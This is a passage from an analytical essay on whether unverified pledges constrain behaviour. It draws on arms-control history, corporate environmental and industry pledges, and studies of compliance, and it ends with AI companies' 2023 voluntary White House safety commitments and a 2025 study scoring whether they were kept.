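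|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The number of large warships and the size of their guns | Exact tonnage, work on remote Pacific islands |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Explosions in the air and large ones underground | Small underground explosions, preparations for new tests |
| Withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Some departures from foreign bases | Warheads in storage and their destruction |
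| US–China pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Break-ins that the victims discovered | Undiscovered break-ins, and the purpose of the others |

### Battleships

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets that none of them could easily afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed not to start building new battleships for ten years.

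Neither this treaty nor the London treaty of 1930, which extended the limits to smaller warships, provided for inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows that the governments thought spies and newspapers would be enough to reveal violations. The British navy expected to hear before long if anyone began building a battleship. Battleships took years to build, so there would be time to respond.

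Most of the cheating involved things that were harder to see. Downs and colleagues note that two American aircraft carriers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, although the United States argued that another clause allowed the excess. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20 percent larger than announced. Japan also broke a commitment not to fortify Pacific islands under its control, which was easier because the treaty did not define "fortification". The British navy had accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, because it was confident they would notice large ones.

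The 1922 treaty changed what governments built. They scrapped old battleships and abandoned new ones, and the United States turned two half-finished battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. Coe and Vaynman find that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, while other kinds of arming continued. Some of the competition moved to cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit.

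The governments with the three largest navies had their own reasons to want cuts. The US Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet it had approved during the First World War, Britain was deep in debt, and the navy was consuming a large share of Japan's budget. Each preferred mutual restraint, but none wanted to stop building alone, so they were in something like a stag hunt. The Washington Naval Treaty ended when Japan's leaders no longer preferred mutual restraint. Japan openly gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, so its rivals had warning.

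### A pause in nuclear testing

The three nuclear powers carried out 116 nuclear tests in 1958 and none in 1959. The United States and Britain had offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31, 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban with the Soviet Union in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too. Each government announced its plans without signing an agreement.

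Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from its fallout and pressure waves. Small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, and in 1959 American physicists argued that a tester could muffle a larger one by setting it off in a huge cavity. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly conducted a few dozen experiments that Soviet scientists could not have detected. Each released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of high explosive. President Eisenhower had decided that these were not weapons tests, though Soviet scientists might not have agreed.

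The promises weakened before anyone resumed testing. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again but said he would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume unless the West did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It exploded more than 50 others that autumn, including the largest in history. Whether the Soviet Union broke its word is debatable, since France was an American ally and the United States no longer considered itself bound.

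The Soviet government must have spent months preparing such a large series of nuclear tests, without giving President Kennedy any firm warning. Rivals could see that testing had stopped, but they had to trust that nobody was preparing to start again. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, and in March 1962 Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

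A short pause would have been a small sacrifice in any case, because both superpowers had just finished intensive test series and had results to study, and public alarm about fallout was growing. But the moratorium lasted nearly three years, longer than they needed for that, so the mutual promises probably prolonged it. It did not stop the arms race, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. In 1963 the three governments agreed to a permanent ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban left out underground tests, after the Americans had asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviets had offered three.

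### Short-range nuclear weapons

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for it to agree. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. The two sides made these pledges in parallel, without a treaty or inspectors.

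Both sides changed their deployments quickly. By July 1992 the United States had withdrawn all the weapons it had promised to withdraw, though it kept some air-dropped bombs in Europe. Moscow had brought its short-range warheads back to Russia from the other former Soviet republics by May 1992. It is much less clear how many warheads Russia has destroyed. Outside estimates of the original Soviet stockpile differ by thousands, so even an accurate count of the remaining warheads would not settle the question. American officials later said that Russia had not fully kept its promises about weapons for its ground forces.

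Both governments had their own reasons to act. After German reunification, American short-range missiles in Germany could hit little besides Germany itself and countries that were no longer enemies. The US Navy found nuclear weapons on ordinary ships a nuisance. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had made Bush worry about who controlled the Soviet warheads, and Moscow did not want to leave any in republics that were about to become independent. Still, Bush had chosen his timing partly to encourage a Soviet response, and Gorbachev's list closely resembled Bush's. Of the four cases, this is perhaps the best evidence that one side's unverified pledge influenced the other's, though it is hard to say how much Gorbachev would have done without Bush's pledge.

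Either side would also have gained little by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. In 1991 each side had thousands of long-range warheads, so a secret store of artillery shells would hardly have affected the balance.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make its adversaries more willing to agree on arms control. Adversaries that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, and those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Soviet politics were highly uncertain in 1991, but that July the Soviet Union had also signed START, a heavily inspected treaty on long-range weapons, with the United States. The two rivals chose opposite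 kinds of monitoring within three months, so the choice must have depended partly on the weapons.

### Commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, promised that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* describes an accompanying twice-yearly dialogue in which officials would review how well each country answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking, but would not inspect anything. The pledge also left both governments free to spy for national security.

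Xi had an immediate reason to agree. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, the United States was preparing to sanction Chinese state companies and officials, which would have overshadowed his first summit in Washington. The Chinese government sent a senior official to negotiate a deal before it could do so. The United States gave up little, since it had always said it did not steal secrets for its companies.

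Nine months later, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word. The main evidence came from *Redline Drawn* (2016) by the security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye identified 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 onward, 182 of them in the United States. Segal and Laskai cite the monthly totals, which fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

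But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to several causes. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Researchers had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and in May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers. Activity dropped further just before Xi's visit, possibly to avoid embarrassing him. Because the decline was already under way, FireEye treated the agreement as one event among many rather than a turning point.

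Detected break-ins could also have fallen because hackers got better at hiding. FireEye mainly saw activity on its customers' networks, and even when it detected a break-in, it often couldn't tell whether the hackers had violated the pledge. Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One had been collecting files on navigation software at an American technology company. The Chinese government could have used such files in missiles, which the pledge allowed, or given them to a Chinese competitor, which it banned.

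By 2018 several security companies were reporting new Chinese attacks on American businesses. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was violating the agreement, though Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* notes that he also said the number of attacks had fallen dramatically. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the renewed attacks. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to win credit for a reorganization it had already planned, which moved the work from noisy military units to more skilled civilian spies. Or it may have held back while relations were good and resumed once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

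In the first case, the pledge misled Americans about a pause that would have happened anyway. In the second, it did some good for two or three years, though the threat of sanctions may have done more. Segal and Laskai note that Chinese attacks increased in Southeast Asia as they fell in the United States, which suggests that diplomacy mattered but doesn't show how much of the effect came from the promise.

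### Do treaties constrain or screen?

In each of these four cases, at least one party already had a reason to do what it promised. Without a comparison group, the cases cannot show how much difference the promises made. Political scientists have studied that question in other ways, and they disagree about whether treaties constrain governments or merely attract the ones already willing to comply.

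Downs and colleagues compare what arms treaties required with what governments were already planning. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties went further, and START cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent. But by then the Soviet political system was collapsing, so its earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. The same objection applies to the withdrawals of 1991–92.

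Their explanation is that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as an agreement requires larger concessions. In their example, two countries each start with a 100 percent tariff and agree to reduce it. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent reduction, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent. On this view, states that cannot punish cheating keep their agreements mainly because those agreements require little of them.

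In the dispute over the International Monetary Fund's rule against payment restrictions, von Stein used yearly records of up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of their yearly records, and non-signatories did so in 76 percent of theirs. To find out how much of this gap came from signing, von Stein jointly estimated three equations, one for who signs, one for how signatories behave, and one for how non-signatories behave.

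The method checks the errors of these equations for signs of hidden motives. Some governments may sign even though their economic circumstances suggest they wouldn't. If those governments also restrict payments less than their circumstances suggest, something unmeasured, such as a belief in open markets, is probably behind both. Von Stein found a strong correlation of this kind among signers. With an adjustment for it, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted its restrictions, and made almost no difference after that.

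Simmons and Hopkins rebuilt this model and changed one feature at a time. When they assumed no hidden motives, the effect for countries one year past their last restriction was 16.4 points. Allowing for hidden motives reduced it only to 12.9. The largest part of the drop from Simmons's original 27 points came from how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. They also found that one of von Stein's variables predicted signing perfectly, so the estimates would not approach the true values even with unlimited data.

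The study took 66 countries that had signed and searched 1,634 six-year periods for close matches, drawn from other countries' histories or the same countries' earlier histories. Each match had to have the same record of restrictions over the four years before signing and be similar in wealth, trade and other respects. As a rough measure of political will, the study included whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital and joined the main trade agreement. It found matches for 42 to 47 of the signers, depending on how gaps in the data were filled. In the year after signing, signers were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points.

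Von Stein's method is meant to correct for unmeasured motives, but it needs strong assumptions about how those motives are distributed. Matching needs fewer such assumptions but doesn't account for unmeasured motives. It also may not separate the effect of signing from the effect of meeting the conditions for signing. The IMF rarely let a country sign while it still had restrictions, yet in one of the matched samples about two thirds of the signers had them the year before. Part of the 24 points may therefore reflect what countries had to do to sign rather than any lasting sense of obligation.

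A later matching study of the same rule, by Warren and co-authors, found that compliance changed when a country's government moved to the left or right. A change of government is a useful test because the new government may not share the motives of the one that signed. The finding also suggests that any single figure for the effect of signing will be misleading.

Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger technical argument, but their result applies to a promise that others can check. The IMF reviews its members' policies every year, and a foreign supplier soon notices if customers can't pay, so a government that breaks its word risks its reputation. That risk can do much less to make a government keep a promise about secret conduct.

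Screening is more promising for pledges without inspection. Von Stein suggests that signing gives markets information because joining takes effort that an insincere government would not make. That could work even if nobody can monitor the signers later, provided joining requires a demanding step that others can see. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons ban without taking any such step.

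### Why states settle for less

Governments seldom let each other's inspectors in to check for secret cheating, even though inspectors cost far less than weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors good enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

In their model, one state might arm secretly and another wants to stop it. The first state's compliance is worth a reward of up to S, which is what the two save by avoiding an arms race. A secret attempt costs k and succeeds within a given period with probability λ. Success would bring the cheat a gain of G. If the attempt hasn't yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. The cheat loses the reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons become known, or if it is caught. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can hold only if

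[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the other side must be able to detect at least 22 percent of attempts. If the chance is 20 percent, it must be able to detect at least 63 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. It is easy to meet for battleships but much harder for weapons that a state can produce quickly or in factories that also make civilian goods.

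The security requirement sets an upper limit on inspection. Suppose any inspectors able to detect more than half of all attempts to cheat would also learn enough to make their own government prefer attacking to keeping the deal. The first deal would still be possible, since it requires detecting only 22 percent, but the second would not, because no level of inspection could satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the suspected state could allow as much inspection as necessary.

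Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but disagreed about inspections. An aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so France would not accept limits without inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would reveal that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany if it learned how weak Britain was. The naval treaties avoided this dispute because they didn't need inspectors.

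Iraq is a more extreme example. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct UN inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors thorough enough to prove that Iraq had no weapons might therefore have helped someone kill Saddam. Most senior American officials instead took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

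Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing how permitted missiles worked. Better spying from a distance can also help. Coe and Vaynman argue that a freeze on missiles failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded in 1972 largely because satellites had improved in between.

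The argument also fits the two nuclear cases above. Soviet leaders' distrust of foreign inspectors made it hard to agree on visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. An inspector who counted warheads in a bunker might learn how they were built and guarded. But officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can use secrecy as an excuse. In the 1980s Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals' objections to inspection had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

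Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state that detects cheating will respond. Downs and colleagues cite a political scientist, Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval limits and that domestic politics discouraged it from acting on the ones it knew about. A government that doubts it would act on what inspectors found has less reason to insist on inspections.

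## Do companies keep public pledges, and do rivals react?

Arms pledges are too few and too different from each other to measure their effects statistically. Companies make thousands of public pledges, mostly about the environment, and usually some of their competitors make none. Researchers can therefore compare companies that pledged with companies that didn't, although the companies themselves choose whether to pledge.

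### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favorable view of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association started a program called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Members graded their own progress every year, and nobody outside the company had to check the grades.

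The codes set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left the amount to each company. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices, which would not have made its factories any cleaner.

To find out whether members' factories got cleaner, King and Lenox used the emissions data that American plants must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

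Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly than non-members. After the program began, non-members' yearly reduction in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. When King and Lenox compared individual plants instead of whole companies, the gap was smaller, with increases of 13 points for non-members and 6 for members.

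Dirty companies usually find it easier to improve, so members' slow progress is more striking than it looks. King and Lenox suspect that some companies used the program as a "smoke screen", because membership made them look like their cleaner competitors and eased the pressure on them. But they are cautious about concluding that the program did harm. When they used a stricter method, comparing each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

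The comparison would also miss any benefit that reached both groups. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, the pledge changed competitors' behavior more than that of the companies that made it.

### Banks that promised to stop financing emissions

In 2021 a group of large banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Members promised to align their lending with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 and to name the industries where they would act first. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, studied the pledge using confidential records of nearly all business lending in the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in the records, 34 had joined. Those 34 had average assets of 446 billion euros, against about 30 billion for the others, and had been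 lending a larger share of their money to mining, which includes coal, oil and gas.

In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that members reduced lending to the industries they had targeted. But their lending did not change differently from that of banks that had made no pledge, so the pledge was probably not the reason, and a before-and-after comparison of members alone would have been misleading.

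The later version simultaneously compares lending before and after a bank joined, lending to targeted and other industries, and lending by members and non-members. Some of the estimates also compare loans from different banks to the same borrower, so that a fall in the borrower's demand for credit isn't mistaken for a bank's decision to lend less. Sastry and colleagues found no sign that members cut off the industries they had targeted, and could rule out a reduction in lending of more than 2.6 percent relative to other banks. Members did not charge those industries higher interest either, and they did not increase their financing of renewable power any faster than other banks.

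Many banks say they would rather help polluting customers change than abandon them. But companies that borrowed from member banks were no more likely to set climate targets after their bank joined, and the borrowers' verified emissions did not fall significantly.

Joining did improve the banks' reputations. Agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters raised members' overall ratings by more than half a notch on average.

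The study doesn't prove that the banks broke their word, because it ended years before their first targets, which were for 2030. It also can't detect an effect that spread to non-members. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* reports that members voted to relax the alliance's rules. The alliance closed in October 2025, before anyone could judge it by its own deadline.

### Targets that disappeared

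Many other climate pledges have already reached their deadlines. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, checked the results for 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting their own emissions ended in 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

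Finnair was among the companies that stopped reporting on a climate target. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's 2020 goal was missing from its financial statements in 2020, and it had set new goals for 2025 and 2045. Some companies that dropped a target were replacing it with a more ambitious one. But where Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from the company's own emissions figures, 63 percent would have missed the target. The pandemic explains little of the disappearances, because only 15 percent of them happened in 2020.

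Companies that missed a target faced almost no consequences. The researchers found no significant drop in share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of press coverage, and no increase in shareholder protests. Journalists reported on only 3 of the 88 failures. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, which most of the 88 did not do. In the days around the news, two of the three, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, lost 6 and 4 percent of their market value relative to what investors would normally expect. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that companies had good reason not to admit missing a target.

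Setting a target, by contrast, brought better ratings and more favorable coverage. A company could therefore benefit from making a promise and expect no penalty for breaking it. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because they had noticed that missing a target brought little penalty.

The 61 percent figure does not show that targets reduce emissions, because the companies chose their own targets, reported their own results, and already had better environmental records than companies without 2020 targets. The finding about penalties is stronger because the researchers could compare companies that missed their targets with companies that met them. Anyone willing to read years of company disclosures could have checked these pledges, but almost nobody did, so in practice a company that missed its target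 was about as safe from penalties as one whose pledge could not be checked.

### Soy and satellites

The evidence is much better for a promise about the Amazon rainforest. In July 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the traders that bought most of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed not to buy any from newly cleared land. The geographer Holly Gibbs and her co-authors found that nearly 30 percent of new soy fields had replaced forest in the two years before this moratorium, compared with about 1 percent by 2014.

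But deforestation was falling anyway, because the Brazilian government was enforcing its laws more strictly. To separate the two causes, the environmental economist Robert Heilmayr and three co-authors compared land that suits soy with land that doesn't, both in the Amazon and in the neighboring savanna, where the moratorium did not apply. In 2020 they estimated that the moratorium had prevented about 18,000 square kilometers of clearing in ten years, give or take 9,000.

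Satellites explain much of this success, because they showed where forest had been cleared, and a public register of properties let traders identify whose land it was. Heilmayr and his co-authors concluded that the moratorium depended on both. But satellites also covered Amazon land unsuitable for soy, so monitoring alone can't explain why deforestation fell further on suitable land. Soy farmers also knew that their main customers might refuse their crop if they cleared forest.

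Satellites could show which fields farmers had cleared, but not whether traders kept their promise not to buy soy grown there. A farmer could have sold that soy to a trader through a neighbor, so the agreement relied on audits to check for such sales.

An industry can sometimes restrain itself with less public scrutiny. King and Lenox describe the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects its members' reactors. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of it, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He also thought it had unusual advantages, because its members were few and hardly competed, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its findings on a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The evidence is weaker than for soy because the program has no comparison group.

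King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs tend to combine outside pressure with impartial checks. The chemical industry moved in this direction and by 2002 had added a compulsory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### When carmakers announced their plans

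A pledge can also matter because competitors respond to it. Good data on this are hard to find because researchers need a long record of both the announcements and the responses. One such record comes from the American car industry, where for decades a trade journal published how many cars each company planned to build in a given month, up to six months ahead, along with later revisions. The companies were free to change these plans, and on average they built about 6 percent fewer cars than they had announced.

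Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, examined nearly 7,000 production plans announced by automakers from 1965 to 1995. Companies took their rivals' plans into account when revising their own. When Ford's first plan was higher by 1,000 cars, General Motors raised its own next plan by 196. Ford responded to General Motors and Chrysler, and Chrysler responded to Ford. Actual production moved in the same direction.

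Doyle and Snyder think it unlikely that shared news, such as a fall in interest rates, fully explains why companies seem to respond to each other. If one company were just quicker to act on news, the others would appear to follow it, but Ford and General Motors each followed the other.

The carmakers responded differently to strikes. When a strike cut one company's production, its competitors built more cars than they had planned. Doyle and Snyder argue that a low production plan suggested weak demand across the industry, while a strike hurt one company and gave the rest an opportunity. If an AI company pauses training, its competitors may slow down too because they think it has found a danger that their own models share, or they may try to get ahead because they think the problem is limited to that company.

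Similar announcements have affected investment in factories. Doyle and Snyder summarize a 1997 study in which Christensen and Caves looked at pulp and paper companies that announced new capacity and sometimes abandoned the project. After a competitor announced a project, a company was more likely to abandon its own if the market had many producers, and less likely if it had only a few. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so if they react as the paper companies did, the announcement of a giant data center may make competitors less likely to abandon their own plans to build one.

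### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

Airline executives came closer to a pledge than the carmakers, who announced plans but did not promise restraint. Managers of listed American companies discuss their results with financial analysts in quarterly public calls, and competitors can listen. From late 2002, the older American airlines mentioned "capacity discipline", meaning a reluctance to add seats, in 54 percent of their calls, according to ProMarket.

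*Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2021) compared transcripts from 11 airlines with the number of seats each airline offered every month on each route. When all the older airlines on a route had talked about discipline in the previous quarter, they offered 2.02 percent fewer seats there. That is more than half the normal change in capacity on comparable routes, which was 3.67 percent.

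Aryal and colleagues found that whether an airline cut seats after talking about discipline depended on which other airlines had also talked about it. This is evidence against another explanation, that the airlines expected fewer passengers, told their investors so, and cut seats for that reason. In that case, an airline should have cut seats after talking about discipline regardless of what the others had said.

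| Who had talked about discipline | Seats offered |
|---|---|
| All the older airlines on the route | About 2% fewer |
| All but one of them | No reduction |
| One airline, on its own | No reduction |
| An airline with no competitor on the route | No reduction |

An airline also did not change the number of seats it offered when all its older competitors had talked about capacity discipline but it had not. This is evidence against the idea that airlines were only learning about demand from each other, as the carmakers seem to have done, because an airline could learn from its competitors' statements without making any itself.

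The study can't entirely settle whether the talk caused the cuts, because executives chose when to speak and may have reached an understanding some other way before referring to it in public. But the pattern is what one would expect if each airline was willing to hold back only when the others were. In 2008, Alaska Airlines executives came close to saying this. They said that the industry needed cuts, that they would start making some, and that if competitors took advantage they would be "very capable of reversing those actions".

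### How talk can replace a contract

An airline that offers fewer seats can charge more for them, but most of the benefit disappears if a competitor adds flights. So in any one quarter, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is possible because they compete again every quarter.

Suppose mutual restraint earns an airline $1 million more per quarter than all-out competition, and adding flights earns it a further $2 million per quarter until its competitors respond. If they respond after one quarter, the airline gains $2 million once, then loses $1 million in every quarter that the restraint would otherwise have lasted. Cheating therefore loses money if the restraint would have lasted more than two further quarters. If competitors needed a year to notice, the airline would gain $8 million first, and cheating would lose money only if the restraint would have lasted more than two further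 years.

Talk doesn't change these amounts, but it can reassure each airline that the others are ready to hold back. It also helps them agree on what holding back means. Without that agreement, an airline whose planes are emptier than usual can't easily tell whether a competitor has cheated or fewer people are flying, and may start a price war by mistake. Executives can also face lawsuits if they mislead investors on an earnings call, which gives rivals some reason to believe what they say there.

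Airlines are easier for rivals to monitor than AI developers, because they have to sell their seats. A competitor may not notice extra flights immediately, but it can find them in the schedules. The airline study is therefore good evidence that companies can coordinate without a contract, but much weaker evidence that they could do so if nobody could see who was cheating.

The same coordination can harm customers. Aryal and colleagues found that fares were higher when the airlines talked about discipline. In 2015 the US Department of Justice began investigating whether airlines had colluded to limit seats, and passengers sued four airlines, two of which, American and Southwest, later settled. Regulators face an awkward choice because securities law encourages companies to tell investors their plans, while antitrust law discourages them from telling competitors.

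It can be hard to establish whether companies' talk about future output is collusion, even with decades of data. Doyle and Snyder thought the evidence for collusion among carmakers was "at best mixed". Bertomeu, Evans and colleagues later built a model of companies that collude without an explicit agreement, and tested it on 31 years of carmakers' forecasts. In *Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure*, they report that carmakers published fewer and shorter-range forecasts when they were more concerned with short-term profit. That fits collusion, since a company focused on the short term has less to gain from colluding.

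Good intentions don't necessarily protect a pledge from antitrust law. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority opened a case against the soy traders, treating the moratorium as a possible cartel. Republican state attorneys general in the United States raised antitrust objections to the net-zero alliances, even though Sastry and colleagues found no sign that the banks had cut lending. King and Lenox write that antitrust rules often limit how far an industry can penalize members that ignore a joint code. AI companies that want to slow down together face the same difficulty.

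### Do pledges replace laws or prepare them?

A pledge can be aimed at lawmakers as well as competitors. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a company that faces both activists and a government regulator. The company restrains itself to head off regulation, while the activists keep up a boycott to make regulation more likely. A pledge of this kind achieves the company's aim if lawmakers lose interest in regulating.

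In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) gave voters, environmental activists and government officials information about voluntary environmental programs and asked what regulation they wanted. Fairly modest programs reduced all three groups' support for strict rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Since the researchers controlled what people were told, the information itself must have changed their answers. These survey answers may not predict votes in a legislature, where lobbyists and party leaders also have influence.

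If pledges do weaken support for laws, even a pledge that companies keep can leave the public worse off. Suppose an industry faces a 60 percent chance of a law that would cut its pollution in half, for an expected cut of 30 percent. If the companies promise a 10 percent cut and deliver it, but the pledge lowers the chance of the law to 30 percent, the expected cut falls to 22 percent. Studies that compare members with non-members, like those of the chemical companies and the banks, can't detect this harm because a law would have applied to both groups.

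The condition that nearly every company must join matters for AI, where most of the leading American developers have signed the same White House accord. If pledges weaken support for legislation only when this condition is met, a company that refuses to sign may unintentionally help sustain that support.

Pledges could also make regulation more likely. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, consider whether public support for a law grows after companies adopt a practice voluntarily, with sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs among their examples. Opponents of a law can't easily call a practice impossible or ruinous when large companies already follow it. A company that has paid to change its practices may want a law that makes its competitors pay too. And lawmakers can copy a rule that somebody has already tried instead of inventing one.

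The European Union's deforestation law of 2023 looks like such a case. It bans the sale of soy and several other products from land cleared after 2020, much as the Brazilian traders had refused soy from newly cleared land since 2006. The resemblance doesn't prove that the moratorium led to the law, and the EU has postponed the law's start more than once. But the law carries fines and covers companies that never promised anything.

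## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments?

AI companies made their first joint safety commitments only in 2023, whereas researchers could follow carmakers' announcements for three decades. Researchers could also compare thousands of chemical plants, but just 26 companies have signed either of the two sets of AI commitments that are old enough to judge, one made to the White House and the other at a summit in Seoul. Several outside groups have already checked what those companies did next.

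### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues. The table summarizes the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* and adds what an outsider can check.

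| Promise | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts probe models for dangers (red-teaming) | That a company reports tests, but not how hard the testers tried |
| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | Who belongs to a forum, but not what its members tell each other |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Almost nothing |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | The program and its rules |
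| Mark AI-generated audio and images | The marks |
| Publish reports on what models can and can't do | The reports |
| Prioritize research on risks to society | Published papers, but not budgets |
| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Projects the company announces |

In the July 2023 text, the promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the leaders could launch new models without being bound by them. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

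In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point on an indicator if documents it had published by December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with the other authors.

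The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent). Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

### When a zero means silence

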